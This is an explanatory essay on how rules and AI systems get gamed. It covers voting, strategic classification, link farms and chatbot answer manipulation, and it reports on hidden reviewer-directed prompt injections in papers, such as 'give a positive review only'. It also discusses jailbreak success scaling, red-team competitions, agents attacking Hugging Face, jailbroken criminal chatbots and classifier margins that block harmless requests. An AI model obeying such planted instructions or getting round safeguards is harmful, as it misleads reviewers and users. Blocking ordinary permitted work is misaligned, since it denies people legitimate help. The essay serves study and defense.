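| 4 | Austen | Brontë | Conrad |
| 2 | Brontë | Austen | Conrad |
| 3 | Conrad | Brontë | Austen |

If everyone votes honestly, Brontë drops out with two votes, both pass to Austen, and Austen beats Conrad 6–3. Suppose one of Conrad's three supporters puts Brontë first instead. Austen then has four votes, Brontë three and Conrad two, so Conrad drops out and Brontë beats Austen 5–4. She prefers Brontë to Austen, so she gained by misreporting her preferences, without breaking any rule.

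A different voting rule would not solve the problem. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that pick one winner from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three candidates can win under such a rule, then either one voter always decides the result or a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking.

The theorem does not show how often such situations arise or how easy they are to recognize. The Conrad supporter, for example, had to know roughly how eight other people would vote. The theorem also assumes that voters may rank the candidates in any order, and it does not apply to some rules because people's preferences are more predictable than that.

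In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a vase is worth £100 to Ana. If the highest rival bid is £80, an honest bid of £100 wins her the vase for £80. Any other winning bid gets her the same price, and a bid below £80 loses her a £20 gain. If the highest rival bid is £120, she can win only by bidding more, and would then pay £120 for something worth £100 to her. Whatever the others do, she can't do better than bid what the vase is worth to her.

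Under the median rule, nobody can gain by lying about their preference, provided each person prefers outcomes closer to their own ideal. For example, five flatmates want the thermostat at 17, 18, 20, 21 and 24 degrees. If they set it to the average, they get 20, but the one who wants 24 can raise the average to exactly 24 by claiming to want 44. If they use the median, the middle value, they also get 20, and claiming 44 changes nothing. The flatmate who wants 18 can move the median only by naming a number above 20, which would make the room warmer.

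Economists call such rules strategy-proof, and they refute the claim that every algorithm can be gamed. The guarantee is narrow, though. It covers one person who misreports alone. Two bidders can still agree that one of them will bid low, and a seller can plant a fake bidder at £99. The median rule also needs preferences with a single peak. A flatmate who likes both a cold room and a hot one, but nothing in between, might gain by lying. (Choosing one ballot at random is strategy-proof for any preferences, but even Gibbard, who studied the rule, thought it left too much to chance.)

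### A game with a published rule

These rules don't help a bank much, because all its applicants would prefer to get the loan, and the bank wants to know who will repay. It has to infer this from features that applicants can change, such as how many credit cards they hold.

Hardt and colleagues describe this as a game with two players, the designer of the rule and the people it classifies:

1. The designer publishes a rule that accepts some people and rejects others.
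2. Each person sees the rule and decides whether to change their features, which costs something.
3. The designer applies the rule to the changed features, but wants the decision that suits each person's original features.

People change their features if acceptance is worth at least as much to them as the change costs. Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone whose score is naturally 600 or more, and sets the cutoff there. Acceptance is worth 1 to each applicant, and raising a score costs 0.2 per 10 points, perhaps for opening new accounts, which is unrelated to whether they will repay. Applicants will raise their scores by up to 50 points, so anyone who starts at 550 or above can pass.

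The bank can anticipate this and raise the cutoff to 650. Then only people at 600 or above will find it worthwhile to meet it, which is what the bank originally wanted.

| Natural score | Cutoff at 600 | Cutoff at 650 |
|---|---|---|
| 540 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 560 | Pays 0.8, accepted | Rejected |
| 610 | Accepted | Pays 0.8, accepted |
| 640 | Accepted | Pays 0.2, accepted |
| 660 | Accepted | Accepted |

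The higher cutoff corrects every wrong decision, but it doesn't stop the gaming. Unqualified people between 550 and 600 no longer inflate their scores, while qualified people between 600 and 650 now have to inflate theirs to get what they already deserved.

Hardt and colleagues proved that when costs have a simple structure like this one, a computer can efficiently find a rule that is nearly as accurate as any rule could be. For arbitrary costs, no computer can do this efficiently unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. They also simulated gaming on review spam data from a Brazilian social network, and their approach beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little.

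Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the social burden as the average cost that qualified people would have to bear to be accepted. They proved that, under fairly general assumptions, making a classifier more accurate than it would be with the naive cutoff always increases this burden. A bank could also set its cutoff halfway, at 625. It would then accept some unqualified people, those with scores from 575 up, but only qualified people below 625 would have to raise their scores.

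The burden isn't equal either. Suppose a second group of applicants pays twice as much per point and can afford only 25 points. With a cutoff of 640, applicants in the first group can pass with a starting score of 590, while those in the second need 615. The bank then accepts some unqualified people from the first group and rejects some qualified people from the second. No single cutoff prevents both errors, because the bank needs a cutoff of at least 650 to keep out everyone who is unqualified and at most 625 to let in everyone who is qualified.

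Hu, Immorlica and Wortman Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, found this pattern whenever one group faces higher costs to game the rule and the designer has to use the same rule for everyone. Their real-life example is the SAT, the American university entrance test, since richer families can buy preparation courses and pay for several attempts. They also found that subsidizing the poorer group can leave both groups worse off and help only the designer, because the designer responds with a stricter rule.

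Milli and colleagues looked at about 300,000 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. If a lender raises its cutoff to guard against gaming, the burden therefore falls more heavily on reliable Black borrowers. Milli and colleagues used real scores but assumed how hard it is for borrowers to raise them.

The approach also assumes that people change their features without changing what the features are meant to measure. That is true of unread books, but an applicant who raises her score by paying off her debts has become a safer borrower, and the bank should welcome that.

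### When secrecy helps

A bank might prefer to keep its rule secret, but people can still find out about it. Secrecy does make gaming harder, since parents can't buy books for a test they don't know about. But Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who traded tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's recommendations, and in Germany volunteers collected people's credit records to reverse-engineer a secret national score.

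Secrecy can also hurt the bank. Suppose it raises its cutoff to 650, expecting qualified applicants to inflate their scores to reach it, but keeps the cutoff secret. An applicant with a natural score of 620 guesses that the cutoff is 640, pays 0.4 to get there, and is rejected, so the bank loses a good customer.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the resulting loss of accuracy the price of opacity:

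price of opacity = error rate when people must guess the rule − error rate when they know it

The study used about 20,000 real loan applications and simulated how applicants would respond to a bank's lending rule. When each applicant had seen only a few other people's results, keeping the rule secret lowered the bank's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. When each had seen more than 4,000 results, secrecy still lowered accuracy by about 4 points. Secrecy can also improve accuracy, so the result is a warning specifically to banks that design a rule for applicants who know it and then keep it secret.

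Poorly connected people suffer most. In one simulated case, a woman would have got her loan if she had reported her true features. But the lender had refused nearly everyone she knew, so she misjudged its rule, changed her features to fit what she thought it was, and was refused.

In simulations in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), a secret but fixed rule lost all the benefit of secrecy once people had seen about 100 of its decisions. A rule that the designer draws at random from a published collection did better, because even someone who knows the whole collection can't tell which rule will apply to them. The random draw is a bit like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle, because the designer can publish everything else. However, two identical applicants may get different answers, which is hard to justify to the one who was refused.

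A designer can also reveal part of the truth. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) gives the example of a firm that announces that its job interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, but doesn't say which. A candidate who is good at both is ready for either test, but one who is good at only one has to learn the other, and may decide that it isn't worth the effort.

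On artificial data designed to show the effect, a rule that ignored gaming got 62.9% of decisions right, and the best fully published rule got 88.4%. Announcing two possible rules raised this to 94.5%, and three to 99.2%. In another artificial test, the burden on qualified people fell as the number of possible rules grew, then rose again, so a little ambiguity was better for them than none or a lot. The result depends on people preparing for the worst case. Candidates who would rather gamble on one topic would behave differently.

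### Search results and chatbots

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, published their method for ranking web pages, PageRank, in 1998. It counts links as votes, and a link from a highly ranked page counts for more. In one version of the formula, on a scale where an average page scores about 1,

rank of a page = 0.15 + 0.85 × (sum of rank ÷ number of outgoing links, over all pages that link to it).

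A page that nobody links to has a rank of 0.15. If its only link goes to a shop, it adds 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.13, to the shop's rank. But pages are easy to make, and a thousand empty ones add about 128, which makes the shop look far more important than an average page even though no independent person has linked to it. A collection of pages like this is called a link farm.

A link farm is a form of gaming, because the formula processes the links it receives as designed. The mistake was to assume that people would link only to pages they found useful, which was reasonable before rankings were worth money. Google now forbids many practices, including buying links for ranking purposes, excessive link exchanges and white text on a white background, and may lower a site's rank or remove the site altogether. Under these rules, the owner of a link farm is more like the blackjack player with a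 computer in his shoe than the one who counts cards in her head. If Google also specifies that its ranking should ignore such links, a link farm that gets past its spam detection is closer to a hack.

The same people can now target chatbots that search the web. In 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his own website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", he told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The page cited a South Dakota contest that he had made up. The work took about 20 minutes, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search tools then told people that he was a hot dog champion.

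Germain agreed with his interviewer that he had hacked ChatGPT, but this was gaming too. His page contained a false claim about hot dogs but no instructions to a model, so even a perfect defense against prompt injection would not have helped. The chatbots searched the web, found the only page on the subject and reported its contents, as they were built to do.

The test was also about as easy as possible. Gizmodo notes that hardly anyone searches for this topic, so Germain had no competition. Changing what chatbots say about a famous person or a common disease would presumably be much harder, because thousands of other pages would disagree. But many commercially valuable questions are obscure too. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that by May 2025 people in the industry had noticed companies publishing lists in which they ranked themselves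 the best in their field, and AI answers citing those lists as authoritative.

On May 15, 2026, Google extended its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate its AI answers. Google now has clear grounds to punish sites it catches doing this. But the change doesn't help a chatbot tell a sincere list of the best plumbers in Leeds from one that a plumber wrote to promote himself, and Google's policies don't bind other companies' chatbots.

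### Hidden instructions to reviewers

Some researchers who review papers for scientific journals and conferences now ask a language model to help. In July 2025 reporters at Nikkei Asia found 17 papers that contained instructions to such models, in white or tiny letters that a human reader wouldn't notice. One instruction was "give a positive review only", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) counted 18 such papers, some of which gave the model a detailed framework for its evaluation.

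This is prompt injection, because the author hid an instruction to the model in the paper the reviewer asked it to assess. Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, calls it an obvious extension of hiding instructions in résumés. He traces the idea to early 2023, when the computer scientist Mark Riedl got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to identify him as an expert on time travel.

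Text in a paper is prompt injection, hidden or not, if it tells the reviewer's model what to write, because the author has no authority to give the model orders. Website owners used hidden white text long before chatbots existed, to stuff their pages with popular search terms. That was gaming, because the terms only gave the ranking formula more material to count. An author who puts "our results are a major advance" in his abstract is also gaming at most, because the model should weigh that claim, even if it should then disagree. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, because models identify the speaker largely by style, as Ye and colleagues found, and may follow a sentence that only sounds like an order from the user.

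It is unclear how often models act on the hidden instructions, according to a remark in *Nature* cited in Academica's *Researchers embedded AI prompts in preprints to secure favourable reviews*.

One author planned to withdraw his paper. Another defended the instructions as a trap for reviewers who used AI when they weren't supposed to. Lin treats the practice as a new kind of research misconduct, and the wording of the instructions supports him because they asked for praise, when a trap only has to make the model leave a trace, such as an odd phrase.

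The organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, later set a real trap by adding hidden text to submitted papers that instructed models to use telltale phrases in their reviews, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*. The trap caught reviewers, but some researchers objected that it erodes trust. This is technically also prompt injection, because the instructions work against the wishes of the person using the model. The organizers have a much better excuse than the authors, because they were enforcing a rule and didn't stand to gain from a favorable review.

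### When users game together

People who game a system sometimes have a reasonable complaint about it. Delivery firms and other companies that assign work through an app use algorithms to decide who gets which job and at what price. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) cites research that links this kind of control to low pay, overwork and exhaustion. A group of workers who change their behavior together might affect an algorithm that learns from everyone, though one worker alone has no effect.

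Hardt and colleagues model a group of platform users who pool their data and work out how each member should change their own data so that the platform's algorithm learns what the group wants. They conclude from theory and experiments that even an extremely small share of users can have significant control over the algorithm.

The reason is easiest to see with a rare signal. Suppose a platform learns to predict freelancers' skills from their profiles. Members of a collective, who make up 1% of freelancers, all add the same unusual phrase to their profiles and list the same well-paid skill. If only one in 10,000 of the other profiles contains the phrase by chance, the collective wrote about 99% of the profiles that contain it. An algorithm that learns accurately from its data will then associate the phrase with the skill. The collective is a tiny share of all users, but it has almost no competition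 on its own signal, as in Germain's hot dog example.

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated music fans who add a little-known artist's song to their own playlists at carefully chosen positions, and tested this on a recommendation model that a major streaming company had released. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that fans who controlled less than 0.01% of the training data could increase the song's recommendations up to 40 times, and that joining in takes very little technical skill. Recommendations of other songs stayed largely the same.

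This is arguably legitimate because the fans use their own playlists, add a song they like, and break no rule. The platform profits from their data, and they use the same data to get something back. Workers who do this resemble a union more than they resemble hackers. A platform that objects would have to explain why its preferred ranking deserves protection from the people whose data produced it.

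However, the collective's success may harm other people. *Performative Prediction* (2023), an overview of research on predictions that change what they predict, lists strategies for raising prices on ride-hailing platforms. The extra money comes from passengers, some of whom are poorer than the drivers, though the drivers may deserve it. The method also works without a good cause. A record company with a few thousand fake accounts could promote its own singer in the same way, and a platform that protects itself by ignoring small groups with unusual data would stop both the company and the fans.

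Organizing is also harder than the percentages suggest. One percent of a large platform's users can be a hundred thousand people, and someone has to persuade them all to do the same slightly inconvenient thing. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) points to the old problem of free-riding, which arises because a driver who lets colleagues do the work of raising prices still earns the higher price.

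## What changes when a system has millions of users

A large number of users makes a system easier to exploit in four ways. Rare failures become likely, the users include a few people with unusual skill and patience, and the reward for a successful attack is larger. Finally, a jailbreak that one person finds can work for thousands of people who did nothing to find it, so free riders are less of a problem for attackers than for drivers who try to raise prices together. Scale also helps defenders, though mainly those who run the model themselves.

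### Rare failures become likely

Suppose that each attempt to get a forbidden answer from a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of success. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one says nothing about the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^n.

If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63% over a million independent attempts and 99.3% over five million. A tester who makes 1,000 attempts has only a 0.1% chance of seeing one. A company can therefore test honestly, find nothing, and still have a user cause the failure soon after release.

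Real attempts tend to succeed or fail together because many people copy the same jailbreak from the same web page. In the extreme case, a million people try one jailbreak, which has a one-in-a-million chance of working for all of them and otherwise works for none. The chance that anyone succeeds is then one in a million, compared with 63% if each attempt had the same odds but was independent. The average number of successes is one in both cases, because the shared jailbreak works a million times if it works at all. The chance that an attempt succeeds also rises as attackers learn from failed attempts, and falls as developers fix the jailbreaks they hear about.

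Requests also differ in difficulty, so success grows more slowly than the formula implies. Suppose that half of the harmful requests have a 10% chance of success per attempt, and the other half have a 0.01% chance. The average is about 5%. If every request had that chance, 99.4% of them would succeed at least once in 100 attempts. The real figure is about 50%, because nearly all the easy requests have succeeded by then and hardly any of the hard ones have. It rises to only 55% after 1,000 attempts and 82% after 10,000.

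Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, by the same factor with each further attempt. The average over all requests shrinks much more slowly, roughly as a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts divides the average by the same number. It shrinks more slowly because a small share of requests almost never succeed. For one model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, the average fell faster than a power law because the attacks had succeeded on every request, so there were no very hard cases to slow the decline.

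Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a rule for prediction. If F is the share of requests that have not succeeded after n attempts each, the share after N attempts is about

F × (n/N)^α,

where α is smaller when more of the requests are very hard. Suppose that 60% of requests are still unsuccessful after 100 attempts and α is 0.4. After 1,000 attempts, about 24% will still be unsuccessful. If all requests were equally hard, the figure would be 0.6^10, or 0.6%. With data from 100 attempts per request, the rule predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law, so the rule may be less reliable for much larger numbers of attempts.

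Feng's team also found that the attack that works better on the first attempt doesn't always work better after repeated attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one method started behind another but had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt. Model rankings based on the success rate of single attempts, such as Gray Swan's, might also change when attackers keep trying.

### Forecasting failures from small tests

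A developer who can test a thousand prompts wants to know about the worst of the millions that users will send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate this. It relies on the fact that language models choose their words partly at random. A prompt that a model refuses almost every time may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer, and a tester can measure this chance even if no test has gone wrong yet. The method has three steps:

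1. For each test prompt, estimate the chance that the model gives the harmful answer, either by sending the prompt many times or from the probabilities the model assigns to words.
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest chances, and fit a line that shows how the highest chance rises with the number of prompts.
3. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

The line comes from the statistics of extremes, which engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Its main assumption is that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the logarithm of the highest chance of success by a constant factor. For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10^−6) chance of success, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third twice more,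 to about 1.78, the worst prompt in 100,000 should have a chance of 10^−1.78, or 1.7%. A developer whose worst test prompt worked once in 10,000 tries can therefore expect that some user will have one that works about once in 60.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with another model writing 100,000 prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler alternative. Underestimates matter because they give a developer false reassurance.

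A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could then mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. But such a forecast is still more useful to the developer than a test in which nothing goes wrong. The experiments also showed that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt is dangerous, because many small chances add up.

Most experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the chance of any useful answer. A smaller experiment that accepted other correct answers also gave good forecasts. The longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in prompts, but going from a thousand test prompts to the billions of queries that companies process each day is at least a millionfold increase. The researchers expect the trend to continue that far, though nobody has checked. They also assumed that users send the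 same sort of prompts as the testers and don't revise them in response to the model's answers. The method should therefore work better for a large crowd of ordinary users than for one determined expert.

### Unusual skill and patience

Suppose one user in 100,000 has the skill to break a chatbot's safeguards and would spend weeks doing it. A group of 1,000 randomly chosen testers has about a 1% chance of including such a person, while 100 million users would include about 1,000. AI agents now add to the number of possible attackers. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the evaluation group METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

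Public competitions show what a large group of motivated people can do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that Gray Swan held from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Anyone could attack AI agents that ran on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, in areas such as shopping, finance and healthcare. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts for a share of $171,800 in prizes.

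In a competition to attack AI agents, more than 62,000 attempts, or about one in 29, got an agent to violate its policies, for example by showing one patient another's medical records. Every model failed repeatedly. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded in 27% of sessions, compared with 6% for attacks typed directly to the agent. The organizers then tried 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models, including some that weren't in the competition. Most of the models violated their policies on nearly every task within 10 to 100 attempts.

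A few people carry out most of the successful attacks in such competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The top 50 people accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes. The researchers also found five groups of universal attacks, which needed only small changes to work in several scenarios and on several models. The most widely useful worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the five groups came from one person each. A company that had hired the other 460 participants as testers might have missed the most important attacks.

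The success rates and the number of successes don't show how often such attacks happen in practice. In the later competition, participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which real attackers often don't. The organizers also asked companies to turn off their extra filters.

Most users are much less inventive. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) analysed more than two million real conversations and found that jailbreaks were hardly more complex than ordinary chats, even in communities interested in jailbreaking. They think human ability limits how sophisticated jailbreaks become. However, they counted any exchange in which both the user and the model were toxic as a successful jailbreak, so some of their examples may just be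 rude conversations. They also warn that ordinary users could copy more sophisticated jailbreaks from researchers.

### One discovery serves everyone

A burglar who picks door locks has to pick them one at a time, even if they are all the same kind. Schneier (2016), in *Class Breaks*, contrasts this with electronic hotel locks. An attacker who finds a flaw in their design may be able to make a card that opens every door, and if he publishes the software for making it, people with no skill can open the doors too. Schneier calls this a class break, because one vulnerability breaks an entire class of systems.

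If picking a lock takes 20 minutes, a burglar needs about 333 hours to open 1,000 houses. An attacker who spends the same 333 hours finding a class break, a flaw shared by every lock of the same type, can then open a million doors with little further effort. A jailbreak can be reused in the same way. FAR.AI estimated that finding one for Grok 4.5 in chemistry cost $102. If 10,000 people copied it, the cost would come to about a cent each.

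Schneier compares ordinary break-ins to house fires, which strike a few homes every year, and class breaks to earthquakes, which strike the whole town or nobody. If 10,000 houses each have a 1% chance of being burgled in a given year, and the burglaries are independent, there will nearly always be between 70 and 130 of them, and an insurer can plan for that. A class break would instead be a 1% chance per year that someone finds a way into all 10,000 houses at once. The long-run average is still 100 burglaries a year, but most years have none and about one year in a hundred has 10,000. Schneier points out that attackers are worse than earthquakes in one respect, because they study the defenses and look for class breaks on purpose.

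A hosted chatbot is very exposed to class breaks, since everyone uses the same model. One forum post was enough to let anyone dictate Tay's tweets. An attack can also work on other companies' models. Dziemian and colleagues reran 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in their competition. The attacks succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on the weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus. So an attacker who breaks the most resistant model may be able to break many of the others. But an attack can fail when repeated, even on the model it first beat.

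People have made jailbreaks easy to copy. From early 2023 to 2024, the website JailbreakChat let users upload reusable jailbreaks and vote on which ones worked, according to *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025). The site listed the most popular first, so visitors could copy one that others had already tested. People also share jailbreaks on the chat service Discord, where *PrompTrend* (2025), a study of online communities, first found 42.9% of the jailbreaks it tracked. However, only 2.8% of the attacks from Discord succeeded in the study's tests.

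In December 2025, Reddit banned its ChatGPT jailbreak community, and X published new terms that forbid jailbreaking from January 2026 (PiunikaWeb, 2025). Bans like these make jailbreaks harder for casual users to find, and possibly for developers too, since public forums are a convenient place to look for new attacks.

Some sellers offer chatbots that are already jailbroken, so customers don't have to copy anything. Kriminal.ai, a subscription chatbot for criminals, resells jailbroken access to Grok, according to research described in Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*. It appears in Google's search results and publicly lists five price levels.

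### A larger prize

An attack that costs a lot to develop can still be profitable if it reaches enough people. Suppose a scheme to influence a chatbot's recommendations costs £50,000 and earns one penny for each of the chatbot's users. With a million users, it brings in £10,000 and loses money. With 10 million users, it brings in £100,000, which gives someone a reason to try it even though the chatbot is no easier to manipulate.

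The market for influence over chatbots fits this pattern. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that companies selling peptides, which some people take to try to improve their health, spammed a Reddit forum for biohackers to change what ChatGPT and Google tell users. Other firms sell this influence as a service. RedRover, for example, advertises "an army of agents" that publish blog and Reddit posts for its clients, according to PPC Land. Germain's test, which got chatbots to call him a hot dog champion, took 20 minutes, but a company with a budget can keep posting for months and try to influence the answers to questions that many people ask.

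How much an attacker gains from a system having millions of users depends on the attack. Someone who hides instructions in web pages for a chatbot to read benefits from each additional user, who is another possible victim. Someone who wants the chatbot's help with a weapon gains nothing directly from its other users. A larger user base makes jailbreaks more rewarding mainly for people who resell access or want to be famous for breaking a well-known product.

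### How scale helps defenders

A widespread attack is also likely to be reported sooner on a system with more users. Suppose an attack hidden in web pages harms one user in 10,000 each day, and one victim in 1,000 notices and reports it. On average, about 1,000 people become victims before the first report, however many users the system has. A system with a million users has 100 victims a day, so the first report takes about ten days. With 100 million users, it takes less than three hours. An attack on five carefully chosen people would probably go unreported on either system.

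Reports depend on victims noticing an attack, and attackers try to prevent that. In the competition Dziemian's team describes, an attack usually counted only if the agent's final reply gave the user no sign of it. People who jailbreak a model for their own purposes won't report themselves either. In both cases, defenders have to rely on records of what users and models do.

A large service has many such records, which help it keep its detectors up to date. Piet and colleagues built a test from 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dating from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first, but 5.5% nine months later, because people had moved on to new ones. Retraining a detector every week, using its own earlier classifications as labels, reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, though it wrongly flagged 0.1% of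 harmless prompts.

This worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually. A detector trained on its own classifications could misclassify a completely new kind of attack as an ordinary prompt and then learn to let it through. The researchers therefore added a second method, which takes the reusable part of a suspicious prompt, combines it with requests known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. It missed more jailbreaks overall but caught some that the first method didn't. They assumed that attackers don't design their jailbreaks to avoid the detector, but adaptive attackers would.

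Developers also get data from the competitions. Dziemian's team gave each company the attacks on its own models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds of this competition between late 2025 and August 2026. Reflection and other developers are paying for a larger contest, in which people attack agents set up the way companies deploy them.

A company that hosts its own model can fix a flaw for everyone at once, whereas a hotel chain with a faulty lock may have to replace the lock on every door. Creo and colleagues found an apparent example in records of ChatGPT conversations. In June 2023 the model's replies became somewhat less toxic and mostly stayed that way, although users' messages were as toxic as before. The researchers attribute the change to a model update. Their data can't show whether the update also made it harder to get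 help with something dangerous.

Repair time matters more as a system grows. If the company in the example needs two days to stop the attack after the first report, there are another 200 victims on the system with a million users and another 20,000 on the one with 100 million. A large company therefore has to repair flaws much faster than a small one to keep the number of victims the same.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, lack most of these advantages. They don't receive reports or records from people who run the model on their own computers, and can't make those people install a new version. A business that hosts an open-weight model can monitor and patch its own service, but a criminal can keep using an old copy. Fixes to hosted models don't reach rival services either. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes Luciferus, a subscription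 service that can write malware. Its seller offers it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude, which suggests that some criminals find jailbreaking the big chatbots too much trouble.

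## Designing for exploitation that cannot be ruled out

A criminal who gives up on jailbreaking ChatGPT and pays for Luciferus instead hasn't shown that ChatGPT is unbreakable. He has only found that breaking it costs more than it is worth to him. Designers who can't rule out exploitation can still aim for this result. An attacker who is after money will try if

chance of success × gain from success > cost of trying,

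where the cost includes the risk of losing an account or going to prison. For example, a false £300 refund claim with a 2% chance of success is worth £6 on average, so it pays if a try costs £1 of somebody's time. If the airline arranges things so that a fooled assistant can give away at most £30, the same try is worth 60p and no longer pays, though the assistant is just as easy to fool.

The formula doesn't cover people who attack for fun, for a cause or in order to kill. A designer has to reduce these attackers' chance of success or the damage they can do, however much they are willing to spend. Nearly every way of doing so also has some downside for honest users.

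### Where to set a filter

Suppose a chatbot receives a billion requests, of which 10,000 are malicious. Even a filter that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the rest would block about five million innocent requests along with 9,900 malicious ones. Only about one in 500 blocked requests would be malicious, because just one request in 100,000 is malicious in the first place. Checking every flagged request by hand would also be impractical, since at a minute each it would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 40 people.

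A developer can make the filter stricter, but each further gain tends to bring larger drawbacks than the last. The stricter setting here is made up, but the pattern is typical.

| | Original setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests caught | 99% | 99.9% |
| Innocent requests flagged | 0.5% | 5% |
| Malicious requests missed | 100 | 10 |
| Innocent requests blocked | 5 million | 50 million |

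The stricter filter stops 90 more malicious requests and blocks 45 million more innocent ones, or 500,000 for each malicious request stopped. That could be justified if one of the 90 might help someone start an epidemic, but it would be absurd if they were requests for phishing emails.

Anthropic made that kind of choice with Fable 5. The company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band the safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing this would frustrate users.

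The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. For example, a developer might use a classifier that scores the danger of each request from 0 to 100, mainly to stop requests that deserve 80 or more. If the classifier blocks everything from 75 up, a disguise that lowers a request's score by 10 points is enough to get an 80 through. If it blocks everything from 50 up, the same disguise only works for requests that deserve 50 to 59, and an attacker would need to lower the score by more than 30 points to get an 80 through. However, the lower threshold also blocks every honest request that scores between 50 and 74.

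Anthropic put the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by June 30 in this minor category, meaning they reached the margin or slightly beyond but not the core. That is probably right for most of them, though the exploit code in Amazon's report seems to have gone further.

The margin was widest in biology, where Fable 5 launched with almost all questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that tests showed the model could give someone trying to make biological weapons abilities they couldn't find anywhere else. Honest and harmful work can look very similar in this field. For example, scientists developed the high blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

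In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut blocked biology requests by about 85% in the company's tests. People can now ask about their lab results, but the classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists can't use Fable 5 for much of their work. A better classifier can block fewer harmless requests while also missing fewer harmful ones, whereas moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

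Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a less capable model, so a student with a harmless question still gets an answer, perhaps a slightly worse one. False alarms therefore do much less harm than they would if the model refused, so a developer can tolerate more of them.

### When layers help

Companies usually combine several safeguards, an approach known as defense in depth. Anthropic, for example, uses classifiers, refusal training, access controls and later analysis of misuse. If three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are independent, 0.1% of attacks get past all three.

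Misses are seldom independent, though. Suppose 5% of attacks use a trick that fools all three layers, and each layer also misses about 5% of the other attacks. Each layer still misses 10% in total, so a company that tested the layers one at a time would see no difference. But together they now miss just over 5% of attacks, fifty times as many as before.

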